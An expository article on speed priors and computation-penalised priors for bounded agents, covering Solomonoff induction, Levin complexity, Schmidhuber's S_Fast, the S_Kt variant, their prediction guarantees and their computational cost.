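# Speed priors and computation-penalised world models for bounded agents

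## What is a prior over environments, and why charge it for runtime?

A prior is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. An agent learning about an unknown environment needs one because infinitely many rules fit any finite record of observations but disagree about what comes next. The best-known formal choice is the Solomonoff prior, in which hypotheses are computer programs and shorter programs get more weight, however long they run. A speed prior also penalises running time, so it gives low probability to data that take long to compute. Speed priors come from algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures information by program length. They matter mostly for bounded agents, which have limited time or memory for prediction and planning.

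### Programs as hypotheses

Everything the agent observes can be written as one long string of bits. This loses little generality, since *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any inductive inference problem, including classification and regression, can be recast as predicting how a sequence continues. An environment hypothesis, or world model, is a program that produces the observations or assigns probabilities to them. If the agent acts, the program takes its actions as input. "Print 01 forever" is one such hypothesis. A simulation of the entire universe is nearly one, but *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that the program must also specify the observer's location in space and time, since the data come from that one spot.

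The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite table of rules and unlimited tape, and a universal Turing machine can run the programs of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine. The theory mostly uses a monotone version, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right and never erases output. This suits prediction because past observations do not change. Switching to a different universal machine means putting a translator in front of each program, which adds at most a constant to its length. This constant does not depend on the data, but it may be large.

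The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far too few short programs to produce every string of that length.

Learning from data is then ordinary Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest observation, rescales the weights to sum to one, and predicts with the weighted average. Suppose a 20-bit program prints 01 forever and a 30-bit program prints 01 ten times and then only ones. If each extra bit of length halves the prior weight, the first program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the second. Both programs correctly predict the first twenty bits of data, so the ratio doesn't change. If these are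 the only two hypotheses, the agent now gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the next bit being zero. If that bit is a one instead, the first program's weight drops to zero and the second's rises to one.

### The Solomonoff prior

The rule that each extra bit halves the weight has a natural origin in coin flipping. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed deriving prior probabilities from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print a given sequence. In the modern form, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x when its input bits are fair coin flips:

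M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the probability of getting exactly those bits from fair coin flips. The sum includes only programs that end where the machine has read just enough to print x, so it does not also count longer inputs with the same beginning. The predicted probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x). Every program that fits the data stays in the sum, however long it is, but the short ones contribute most of the total.

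M also equals, up to a constant factor, a mixture of all the probability assignments that an algorithm can approximate from below, each weighted by roughly 2^(−K), where K is the assignment's Kolmogorov complexity. So the hypotheses include random sources, such as a coin with a 70% bias, as well as programs that print one fixed sequence.

M is not quite a probability distribution. In an ordinary distribution, the probability of x equals the probability of x followed by a zero plus that of x followed by a one. Under M the two continuations can add up to less, because some programs print x and then loop forever without printing anything more. If such programs hold a tenth of the weight behind x, the predictions for the next bit sum to 0.9. An assignment that can lose probability this way is called a semimeasure. These programs can't simply be removed, because no algorithm can tell in general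 which programs will stop printing. Leike and Hutter proved that M without these programs is even harder to compute than M itself. For some universal machines, no algorithm can produce successive guesses that converge to it. The usual fix is to rescale the two predictions at each step so that they sum to one, and the rescaled prior predicts just as well.

The mixture M is appealing because it predicts well, and the proof is short. A mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms, so M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every computable source μ, where w is the weight of μ in the mixture. Score a predictor by its log loss, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Taking logarithms of the inequality then shows that the total loss of M exceeds that of μ by at most −log w. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out this argument and stresses that the bound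 holds on every sequence, at every length. If the weight of a source is 2^(−500), not knowing the source in advance adds at most 500 bits to the mixture's total loss, however long the sequence. If that source is also deterministic, each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the mixture makes at most 500 wrong guesses in total.

Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes the result as a single distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. But Sterkenburg notes that considering only computable sources is itself an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate.

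### Why no algorithm can compute it

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total each time some program p finishes printing x. The total climbs towards M(x), but we can't tell at any stage how far below M(x) it still is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may yet print x.

No algorithm can compute the predictions of M. If one could, a short program could use it to build a sequence that defeats those predictions. At each step, the program would compute the probability that the next bit is a one, then write a zero if that probability is above one half and a one otherwise. M would give each bit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the first t bits would be at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But because a program generates the sequence, it is one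 of the computable sources in the mixture, so M must give the first t bits at least some fixed positive probability for all t, which is a contradiction. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. It shows more generally that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. Any speed prior that an agent can compute must therefore fail on some computable sequences.

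AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, combines Solomonoff's mixture with decision theory so that it can choose actions as well as predict. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions so far and assign probabilities to the observations and rewards, and these probabilities may not depend on future actions. Each program starts with weight 2^(−K). The agent uses the mixture to calculate the expected total reward of each possible course of action, assuming it will also choose well later, and takes the first action of the best one. Then it updates the weights and plans again. This is harder to compute than prediction alone. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce a series of answers that eventually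 settles on what AIXI would do. A version that accepts a reward slightly below the best is limit computable, although an observer couldn't tell when the series had settled.

### What goes wrong when time is free

A good approximation doesn't solve the problem of M's incomputability, because M can give most of its weight to programs that are too slow to run. Suppose two programs fit an agent's data so far but disagree about the next bit. One is 50 bits long and prints each bit in a microsecond. The other is 40 bits long and needs 2^200 steps per bit, which would take about 5 × 10^34 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second. M gives the slow program 1,024 times the weight of the fast one, so an agent following M would have to wait for a prediction that no physical computer will deliver.

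There is also no limit to how slow such programs can be. In 2000 Schmidhuber observed in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that many of the shortest programs for certain strings have runtimes that no computable function can bound. M is incomputable for the same reason. If a computable function gave the time by which every program that will ever print x has done so, one could run the parallel search for that long and read off M(x) exactly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares the waiting time with the busy beaver numbers, which give the longest runtime of any halting program of a given size and grow faster than every computable function. It also describes a time-limited approximation that performs comparably to every predictor that is both short and fast. The approximation's runtime is exponential in the predictor's length, which is slow, but it is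 finite and can be stated in advance.

A speed prior builds the runtime penalty into the weights it gives programs. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) illustrates this with a monkey typing programs at random. Under M, the monkey types a program and the machine runs it for as long as it takes. Under the speed prior, the monkey must type a time limit before the program, and the output is blank if the program doesn't finish within that limit. The monkey is unlikely to type a long time limit by chance, so slow programs get less weight. If the penalty multiplies each program's weight by one over its runtime, all the programs that take more than t steps can together add at most 1/t to the probability of a string, so an agent that stops its search at t steps knows how large its error can be.

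People have had two different reasons for penalising runtime. One is a belief that whatever generates our observations takes little computation. Schmidhuber framed this as a story about a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes on one big computer. In the first version, *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), the Programmer "does not worry about computation time". By 2000, Schmidhuber had given the Programmer large but limited resources. Such a Programmer would run the universes in the fastest way available and would be less likely to reach those that need a lot of computation, so an inhabitant should think it improbable that its own universe is one of them. Schmidhuber's lecture for a general audience, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, gives an everyday comparison in which most of the files on a computer took microseconds to compute, some took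 seconds or hours, and very few took days. That is a fair description of files, but it is much less clear that physics is similar.

The other reason for penalising runtime is that the agent itself has limited time, which doesn't depend on any assumption about how the world originated. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, treat speed priors as a computable alternative to M, whose incomputability has limited its use. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) studies learning with bounded computation and uses a time-bounded relative of M. Even for this relative, roughly speaking, the probabilities could be computed efficiently only if there were no one-way functions, the easy-to-compute and hard-to-invert functions on which cryptography relies. The method draws approximate samples instead.

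An agent can have either reason for penalising runtime without the other. It might have an enormous computer and still think that the world takes little computation to run. Or it might be convinced that its environment runs on a very slow program, but leave that program out of its calculations only because its own computer is too small to run it.

### A short history

Solomonoff's 1964 article offered four models of induction but, by its own account, few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made the approach mathematically rigorous around 1970. The concern with time came from a separate line of his work. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated that any problem whose solutions are quick to check has a search algorithm that is as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor and a modest additive term. The method that grew out of this theorem runs all programs side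 by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. One extra bit of length therefore counts the same as a doubling of runtime. The smallest sum of length and log runtime among programs that output a given string is now called the string's Levin complexity, or Kt. The 1973 article does not contain that formula, and later authors usually cite a 1984 paper by Levin for it.

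Schmidhuber turned the search method into a prior in the 2000 report and devoted a 2002 paper to it, which is the usual reference for the original speed prior, S_Fast. For more than a decade, the only bounds on its prediction loss covered data drawn from a prior like Schmidhuber's own. In 2016 Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds, analysed how much computation speed priors require, and introduced a variant, S_Kt, that penalises program length less heavily than S_Fast.

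## How do Levin complexity and the speed priors weigh time against length?

Levin complexity counts one bit for each bit of a program's length and one bit for each doubling of its runtime. S_Kt weighs length and runtime in the same way. S_Fast, the original speed prior, counts two bits for each bit of length and one for each doubling of runtime, so a longer program needs a greater speedup under S_Fast than under S_Kt to receive the same weight as a shorter one.

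### One bit per doubling

The Levin complexity of a string x is the cost of the cheapest program that prints it:

Kt(x) = min over p of |p| + log t(p, x).

Here p ranges over the programs that print x, t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so on the reference machine, and the logarithm is to base 2.

Levin complexity weighs time against length by their effect on search time. Suppose we know that some program of k bits prints x within t steps, but we don't know which one. Trying all 2^k candidates for t steps each takes 2^k · t steps, and the logarithm of that number is k + log t. One more bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and doubling the runtime doubles the time spent on each, so each change doubles the total search time. Kt(x) is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search needs to find x.

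On this scale, even very long runtimes add only a small penalty. A program that needs 2^100 steps would take a computer about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. Its runtime adds a penalty of 100 bits, about the same as making the program thirteen characters of plain text longer.

Every n-bit string has a program that contains the string and copies it out. Its length adds a little more than n bits to its Kt score, and its runtime adds about log n bits. A program that runs for much more than n · 2^n steps has a higher score than this, however short it is. The search for the lowest-scoring program can therefore stop at that runtime, so Kt is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

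Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, use prime numbers as an example. A program that constructs an n-bit prime needs a fixed number of bits for the method and about log n bits to specify n, so the prime it prints has very low Kolmogorov complexity. But the fastest deterministic method they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so the prime's Kt is at most about n/2, or around 500 bits for a 1,000-bit prime. Nearly all of this comes from the runtime term, and a faster method would lower it. Conversely, if n-bit primes with a lower Kt exist, one can find them faster by running all programs whose length plus log runtime is small and testing whether their outputs are prime.

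### Running every program at once

Schmidhuber built his speed prior on FAST, a version of Levin's search that runs every program and records its output. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 3, for example, a one-bit program gets four steps, a two-bit program gets two, and a three-bit program gets one. In phase 4, these programs restart with twice as many steps, and the four-bit programs join with one step each. Restarting wastes little time, since all the earlier phases together take about as long as the current one.

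A program p that prints x in t steps finishes in phase i if t fits into its slice of 2^(i−|p|) steps, which is equivalent to |p| + log t ≤ i. The string x therefore first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. If no program is a prefix of another, the fractions 2^(−|p|) add up to at most one, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. FAST then prints every string with a Kt of k or less within 2^(k+1) steps, the figure Schmidhuber gives. Filan and colleagues give every bit string of up to i bits its own slice and get i · 2^i steps for phase i. The extra factor of i does not change the definition of either prior.

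Take an infinite sequence whose fastest program p prints the first n bits within f(n) steps. FAST prints them within about 2^(|p|+1) · f(n) steps. The factor 2^(|p|+1) depends on the program but not on n, so if the program's runtime grows in proportion to n², so does FAST's. An algorithm that listed all strings in order of length would need more than 2^n steps to reach a string of n ones, while FAST needs a number of steps proportional to n. The bound holds for every such sequence simultaneously, even though FAST also runs all the other programs.

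For a 100-bit program, the constant factor is 2^101, or about 2.5 × 10^30. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, warns that the usual notation for growth rates can be severely misleading because it omits large constant factors. He also points out that the exact schedule matters little in theory. A cruder scheme gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. Since FAST is one of the programs on that list, the cruder scheme is slower than FAST by at most a constant factor.

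FAST also doesn't pick out the string one is looking for. Within roughly n · 2^n steps it prints every n-bit string, which includes the first n binary digits of every number, even numbers whose digits no program can compute. Levin's original search tests each output, so it suits problems whose answers are quick to check. A prior doesn't need this test, because it depends only on when each string appears.

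### The 1/t postulate and GUESS

Schmidhuber postulates that the strings FAST can't compute within time t should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. Doubling t should therefore halve this total.

The prior follows in two steps. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so each phase should get half the probability of the one before. Giving phase i a probability of 2^(−i) does this, and the phases after i then have a total probability of 2^(−i). Within a phase, coin flips choose the program, as they do under M. The result is S_Fast, which Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, presented as a new simplicity measure:

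S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|).

The outer sum runs over all phases i, and the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i.

The postulate doesn't single out this prior. It fixes how much probability slow strings get in total, but not how the weight is divided between long and short programs. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt, which divides it differently, also gives a total of at most 1/t to everything that can't be computed within time t. The mathematics doesn't require the exponent to be one either, and a penalty of 1/t² would also favour speed.

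Schmidhuber gave a coin-tossing procedure, GUESS, that samples from S_Fast. GUESS tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads and, if this takes i tosses, sets a time limit of 2^i steps. It then starts the universal machine without a program. Each time the machine needs another program bit, GUESS supplies it with a coin toss and halves the time limit. It stops when the number of steps so far exceeds the limit.

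The procedure shows where the weight of a program comes from. The coin produces exactly the bits of p with probability 2^(−|p|). By then the limit has shrunk to 2^(i−|p|), so p can finish only if i is at least |p| + log t. The chance of needing that many tosses is 2^(−|p|)/t, up to a factor of two. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

2^(−2|p|) / t.

Length counts twice because each bit has to come up right by chance and also halves the remaining time. Filan and colleagues reached the same formula by adding up a program's contributions from each phase. A program p that takes t steps to print x first does so in phase i, where i is |p| + log t, rounded up. It contributes 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|) in that phase and half as much in each phase as in the one before, so the later phases only double its total.

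GUESS always stops, but its average runtime is infinite. A limit of 2^i steps has probability 2^(−i), so each of the infinitely many values of i adds a roughly constant amount to the average. Schmidhuber had earlier used a close relative of GUESS, with a cap on runtime, to search for the weights of small neural networks. He reports that on several toy problems these networks generalised from a few examples far better than traditionally trained ones.

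### S_Kt and a worked comparison

Filan and colleagues defined their variant directly from the cost that Levin complexity minimises:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

Up to a constant factor, GUESS would sample from this prior if it didn't halve the time limit at each program bit. One can also read it as a mixture of Solomonoff priors with different time limits, in which the limit 2^i has probability 2^(−i).

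If Kt(x) is the Levin complexity of x, then 2^(−Kt(x)) lies roughly between the two speed priors. S_Kt(x) is at least 2^(−Kt(x)), because the program that attains the minimum in Kt(x) already contributes that much to the sum. S_Fast(x) is at most about 2^(−Kt(x)), because no program prints x before phase Kt(x).

Suppose two programs fit the data. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps (about a trillion). Program B is 130 bits long and takes 2^8 steps (256).

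| Prior | Charge in bits | Program A | Program B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | length | 100 | 130 | A by 2^30 |
| S_Kt | length + log runtime | 140 | 138 | B by 2^2 |
| S_Fast | 2 × length + log runtime | 240 | 268 | A by 2^28 |

If these were the only hypotheses, an agent using S_Kt would give B a probability of 80%. An agent using M would give it about one in a billion, and an agent using S_Fast about one in 270 million. In this case S_Fast hardly differs from M, which ignores time. S_Fast counts each bit of length twice, so B's 30 extra bits lower its weight by a factor of 2^60, while its speed raises it by a factor of only 2^32. B would have to be more than 2^60 times as fast as A to be more probable. Counting length twice matters most when the data contain noise, because a program has to store the noise bit by bit. The known guarantees on prediction are weaker for S_Fast in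 that case.

The runtimes in the formulas are for printing all the data so far, so the ratio between two programs' weights can change even while both predict perfectly. If A's runtime grows as n² and B's as n, A loses one bit against B each time the amount of data doubles, or about ten bits between a thousand observations and a million. A program whose runtime doubles with every observation loses about one bit per observation. Under M, the ratio between two programs that fit the data stays constant. Schmidhuber proved for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues for S_Kt, that if a program's runtime grows faster than that of some other correct program, its share of the total weight shrinks towards zero. In 2016 Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors with both this property and the 1/t limit.

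### Other ways to charge for computation

The simplest alternative is a hard time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) contrasts Kt with K^t, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps, where t is chosen in advance. The corresponding prior runs the universal machine on coin flips for t steps. A program one step over the limit gets no weight, and a program that finishes early gets no extra weight. With a limit of 2^30 steps, only B gets any weight. With a limit of 2^50, A gets 2^30 times as much weight as B, as it does under M. Filan and colleagues make the same complaint about Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which predicts every source that fits within a chosen polynomial time limit but can fail on sources that need a slightly larger polynomial. S_Kt avoids the choice by spreading its weight over all the limits.

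The randomised version of Kt lets programs toss coins and requires only that they print x with a probability of at least 2/3. Known bounds on description length can be much smaller with this version. Lu and Oliveira report that infinitely many n-bit primes have efficient randomised descriptions whose length grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, compared with n/2 for the best deterministic bound. They also note that the randomised and ordinary measures essentially coincide if certain strong conjectures about removing randomness from algorithms are true, in which case these primes also have short, efficient deterministic descriptions that we don't know.

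A far harsher penalty adds one bit for every step, so weight falls exponentially with runtime. The total is then about 1.1 trillion bits for A and 386 for B. If the penalty applies to the time for printing a whole string, even small differences in speed become decisive. When one program takes three steps per observation and another takes two, the slower program's weight relative to the faster one's halves with every observation. Complexity theorists use a measure called KT, which also adds runtime itself to length but counts only the time for looking up a single bit of the string. The 2026 paper *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* restates a theorem that KT and the size of logic circuits are each at most a fixed polynomial of the other, apart from a small term for the length of the string.

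A memory penalty counts the tape squares a program uses. It can be small even for a long computation if the program reuses the same squares, since a counter of 40 squares is enough to keep a loop going for 2^40 steps. Program A might therefore receive a very small penalty for its trillion steps, or a large one if it fills the tape as it runs.

Circuits offer a way to penalise length and time together. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly its running time if all the gates can work in parallel. A short program can repeat an instruction a million times, but a circuit may need a separate set of gates for each repetition. Depth alone doesn't measure the amount of work done in parallel, so a huge lookup table can be quite shallow.

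Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, build a prior on circuit size. Their circuits take a position in the string as input and return the bit at that position. One version of the prior picks a size of g gates with probability 2^(−(g+1)) and then picks at random among the circuits of that size. The prior needs no reference machine, and it has no halting problem because evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its number of gates. If an agent always predicts with the smallest circuit that fits the data, each definite mistake adds at least one gate to that circuit, which limits the number of mistakes. But a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so the prior suits strings of a fixed length, and an agent whose record keeps growing would need a new prior for each length.

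Writers on AI safety use the term "speed prior" more loosely, often for the preferences of trained neural networks. *Musings on the Speed Prior* applies it to a whole class of priors, including ones that combine circuit size with depth or Turing machine time with description length. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* counts the steps on an average input, while *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests penalising network size, average computation per task, or an estimate of the network's depth as a circuit. These measures can disagree sharply. A program that is slow only on rare inputs does well on average time but badly on worst-case time, and a wide, shallow network does well on depth but badly on size. An argument about one of these priors may therefore not hold for another.

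### The reference machine matters more

Under M, switching to a different universal machine changes the probability of any string by at most a constant factor, because the translator between the machines has a fixed length. But the translator also adds runtime, and it adds more the longer the program runs.

In the best case, simulation adds little to the time penalty. Lu and Oliveira use a universal machine that simulates any other Turing machine with a slowdown of at most a constant times log t. For a program of 2^40 steps, this adds about five bits to the penalty, plus a constant. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) uses the same kind of machine to define KT.

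The slowdown can be much larger between different designs of computer. Dershowitz and Falkovich (2012), in *A Formalization and Proof of the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, use the fact that a Turing machine with several tapes can simulate a random-access machine in quadratic time. A random-access machine, the standard model of an ordinary computer, can reach any memory cell directly instead of moving along a tape. Suppose the change of machine squares every runtime, so that A takes 2^80 steps and B takes 2^16. S_Kt now favours B by 2^34 instead of 2^2. S_Fast switches from favouring A by 2^28 to favouring B by 2^4. M still favours A by 2^30.

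The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that all "reasonable" models of computation can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead (*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, 2026). But polynomial overhead can turn a penalty of 1/t on one machine into 1/t² on another, so the exponent in Schmidhuber's postulate is meaningful only relative to a particular machine. In 2000 Schmidhuber remarked that if one machine generates the universe and an observer estimates the prior with another, the two distributions are essentially the same. We can count on that only if each machine can simulate the other with at most a constant-factor slowdown.

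The word "reasonable" is also vague. The same paper mentions models that add arbitrarily large numbers in a single step, which real computers appear unable to do. With such a reference machine, a hypothesis full of gigantic sums would receive almost no runtime penalty for them. An agent that penalises runtime because its own time is short can use its own hardware as the reference, but one that does so because it thinks the world takes little computation has no obvious machine to choose.

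One way to reduce the dependence is to penalise memory use. The invariance thesis, as Biernacka, Charatonik and Drab (2021) state it in *Strong Call by Value is Reasonable for Time*, allows reasonable models a polynomial overhead in time but only a constant factor in space, so a penalty of one over the memory used would change by no more than a constant factor. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* takes the more drastic approach of measuring runtimes on the scale of the busy beaver numbers, on which differences between machines disappear. Most of the runtimes on that scale are physically unrealisable, as the paper acknowledges, so this approach is of little use to an agent with a deadline.

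### Functions with no fastest program

FAST's guarantee is easiest to state for a sequence that has a fastest program, but some sequences have none. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some computable functions, every program has a much faster equivalent. The equivalent may take only the logarithm of the original's time on all but finitely many inputs. Hutter describes the result as a sequence of ever faster programs of increasing size, and says that no algorithm can generate this sequence.

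Every finite string has a program that prints it in the fewest steps, but the infinite sequence of yes-or-no answers from one of Blum's functions has no fastest program. FAST still matches each program p for that sequence to within a factor of about 2^|p|, which grows with the program's length. As the data accumulate, a speed prior shifts its weight to longer and faster programs and never settles on one. The agent's predictions needn't suffer, because all of these programs print the same sequence, but the agent never arrives at a best hypothesis. Under M, by contrast, the shortest program always keeps the most weight.

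Hutter gets around Blum's theorem by admitting only programs with a proof that they compute the right function within a stated time. His algorithm spends 10% of its time searching through proofs, 10% computing the time bounds it has found, and 80% running the program with the best bound so far. Its runtime is at most five times the best provable bound, plus a multiple of the time needed to compute that bound and a fixed amount of time for the proof search. The algorithm is also only a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program that provably computes the function.

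One program can therefore be nearly the shortest and, for large enough inputs, nearly the fastest, but its one-off proof search restores the trade-off between length and time. To find a proof of k bits, the algorithm has to go through about 2^k candidates, which takes more than 10^90 steps for a proof of only 300 bits. As long as the fast program's own runtime t is much smaller than 2^k, the search takes up nearly all the time, and the runtime term is about k bits instead of log t. The difference, k − log t, shrinks to almost nothing as t approaches 2^k. The proof has to contain the fast program, so k is at least that program's length. While log t is small, the search therefore adds at least about as many bits as the algorithm saves by leaving the fast program out.

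## How well do speed priors predict, and what do they cost to compute?

An agent using S_Kt predicts almost as well as one that knows the source of the data, as long as the source's probabilities can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. S_Fast has the same guarantee only for data without randomness. Both priors take far too long to compute to be used directly. The best general methods take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt, and no algorithm can compute either in polynomial time. These results come from the 2016 paper by Filan and colleagues.

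### The guarantee for S_Kt

The theorem compares an informed predictor, which uses the true source μ, with one that uses only S_Kt. Before each bit, both make the guess with the lowest expected loss, where each loss is between zero and one. If a wrong guess has a loss of one and a right guess has a loss of zero, the total loss is the number of errors.

Let L be the informed predictor's expected total loss on the first n bits. The expected loss of the predictor that uses S_Kt is larger by at most

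2D + 2√(L·D),

where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The source has to be estimable in polynomial time, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the probability of any string up to a constant factor.

D is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under μ to its probability under S_Kt. With M in place of S_Kt, this quantity never exceeds a constant, roughly the number of bits needed to specify the source. S_Kt also penalises the logarithm of the runtime, which is k log n for a runtime of n^k, so D keeps growing, but slowly.

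Suppose the source is a coin that produces a one 30% of the time. The informed predictor always guesses zero and makes about 300,000 errors in a million tosses. If D is 50, the predictor using S_Kt makes at most about 7,850 more errors, less than 0.8% of the tosses. For a source without randomness, L is zero and the bound falls to 100 errors. The value 50 is only illustrative, since D depends on the source and can be much larger for a complicated one.

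In the proof, Filan and colleagues turn the source into a program that decodes strings much as arithmetic coding does, a standard method of data compression. The program divides the interval from zero to one into sections, one for each possible string, and gives each section a width equal to its string's probability. It then reads its input as the binary digits of a point in the interval and prints the string whose section contains that point. Narrower sections take more digits to specify, and a string with probability 2^(−k) needs at most about k + 2 digits.

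The decoder and these digits together form a program for the string. If the prior penalised only length, this program's weight would be the string's true probability times a constant. S_Kt also penalises running time, but the decoder runs in polynomial time, so S_Kt gives the string at least its true probability divided by a polynomial. Improbable strings take longer because the decoder has more digits to read, but the average number of digits is at most about n. Taking the logarithm of the polynomial gives the bound on D, and the bound on loss then follows from a general theorem of Hutter's about prediction with mixtures.

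### Why the proof fails for S_Fast on random data

S_Fast counts each bit of program length twice, including the bits that encode random outcomes. A string with probability 2^(−k) has a program of about k bits, but that program's weight is about 2^(−2k). The proof therefore guarantees only that S_Fast assigns the string at least the square of its true probability, again divided by a polynomial.

For 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the true probability of any particular outcome is 2^(−1000). S_Kt is guaranteed to assign that outcome at least its true probability divided by a polynomial. The guarantee for S_Fast is only about 2^(−2000), which adds 1,000 bits to the bound on D. In general, the bound increases by the entropy of the source, which is the average number of bits needed to record its output. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip, so the bound on D grows in proportion to n. The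 resulting bound on loss is useless because no predictor can lose more than n in n steps.

Deterministic data contain no noise to encode, so the program that generates them has a fixed length, and counting that length twice, as S_Fast does, adds a fixed amount to the penalty. For example, if a 100-bit program prints n bits in n² steps, its total penalty after a million bits is about 140 bits under S_Kt and 240 under S_Fast. Each wrong guess at least halves the prior probability of the data, so the number of errors can't exceed 140 under S_Kt or, up to a small constant, 240 under S_Fast. Each further doubling of the data raises both bounds by two errors.

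Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is false for S_Fast, although the failure of one proof doesn't show that S_Fast predicts random data badly. A rough calculation suggests how the guarantee could fail. Suppose a coin lands on one 70% of the time and S_Fast effectively squares the probabilities. The two outcomes then have weights of 0.49 and 0.09, which an agent would rescale to give one a probability of about 84%. This does no harm if the agent only has to name the likelier outcome. But suppose the agent loses 1 for wrongly guessing one and 0.25 for wrongly guessing zero. A predictor that knows the true probability guesses zero and loses an average of 0.175 per toss. The overconfident agent guesses one and loses an average of 0.3. Its extra loss grows in proportion to the number of tosses, whereas under S_Kt the extra loss grows at most slightly faster than the square root of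 that number.

This isn't a proof, because S_Fast adds up the weights of many programs, and those weights needn't follow the squares exactly at each step. Nobody seems to have settled the question since 2016.

### What the computation costs

To compute S_Fast for a string, we can run FAST phase by phase, add up the weights of the programs that print the string, and stop when the remaining phases can no longer change the total much. The phases after phase k add at most 2^(−k) in total. Every n-bit string has a weight of at least roughly 2^(−2n), because some program copies it out. A little over 2n phases are therefore enough, and they take about 2^(2n) steps if we ignore smaller factors. On a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, this takes about a second for 30 bits of data and about 5 × 10^34 years for 100 bits.

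S_Kt takes far more computation. Programs that run for more than t steps contribute at most 1/t to a string's weight, but a typical n-bit string has a total weight of only about 2^(−n), so we have to run every program for at least 2^n steps to get a useful answer. A program can read up to 2^n bits in that time, so there are about 2^(2^n) programs to check. For ten bits of data and an accuracy of 10%, the method needs about 20,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits.

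Under S_Fast, all programs longer than k bits together contribute at most 2^(−k), so the search can leave them out early. The second penalty on length greatly reduces the computation S_Fast needs, but it also ruins the guarantee for random data.

Both searches finish sooner on data that a short, fast program generates, because such data have a large prior weight and the search can stop while the weight it has not yet counted could still be fairly large. If the sequence is computable in polynomial time, predicting its next bit takes polynomial time with S_Fast and exponential time with S_Kt. The agent also has to compute the weight of the wrong continuation, but a fast program can generate that too, by running the correct program for n bits and then printing the other bit. Specifying n takes about 2 log n bits, and S_Fast counts those bits twice, so the wrong continuation may have a weight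 n^4 times smaller and the search may take about n^4 times as long.

The computation time grows polynomially with the amount of data, but the constant factor can be so large that the agent can't compute even its first prediction. For a generating program of 100 bits, the search with S_Fast takes about 2^200 times as long as the program itself, before counting the factor of n^4.

### A sequence that defeats every fast predictor

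A better algorithm might reduce these computation times, but it could not make them polynomial in general. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm computed S_Kt to within 10%. Putnam's construction, which rules out a computable version of M, would then give a program that always prints the bit the algorithm gives less weight, or a one if the weights are equal.

A predictor that uses the same algorithm, always guessing the likelier bit and guessing zero in a tie, is wrong every time, so it makes n errors on the first n bits. The generating program calls the polynomial-time algorithm only twice per bit, so the sequence is deterministic and computable in polynomial time. On such a sequence, a predictor using S_Kt makes at most a constant multiple of log n errors. An error of 10% in the weights adds a constant to D, so the same guarantee holds for the approximation. For large n, this limit is less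 than n, so the algorithm can't exist. The same argument applies to S_Fast, whose guarantee covers deterministic sequences.

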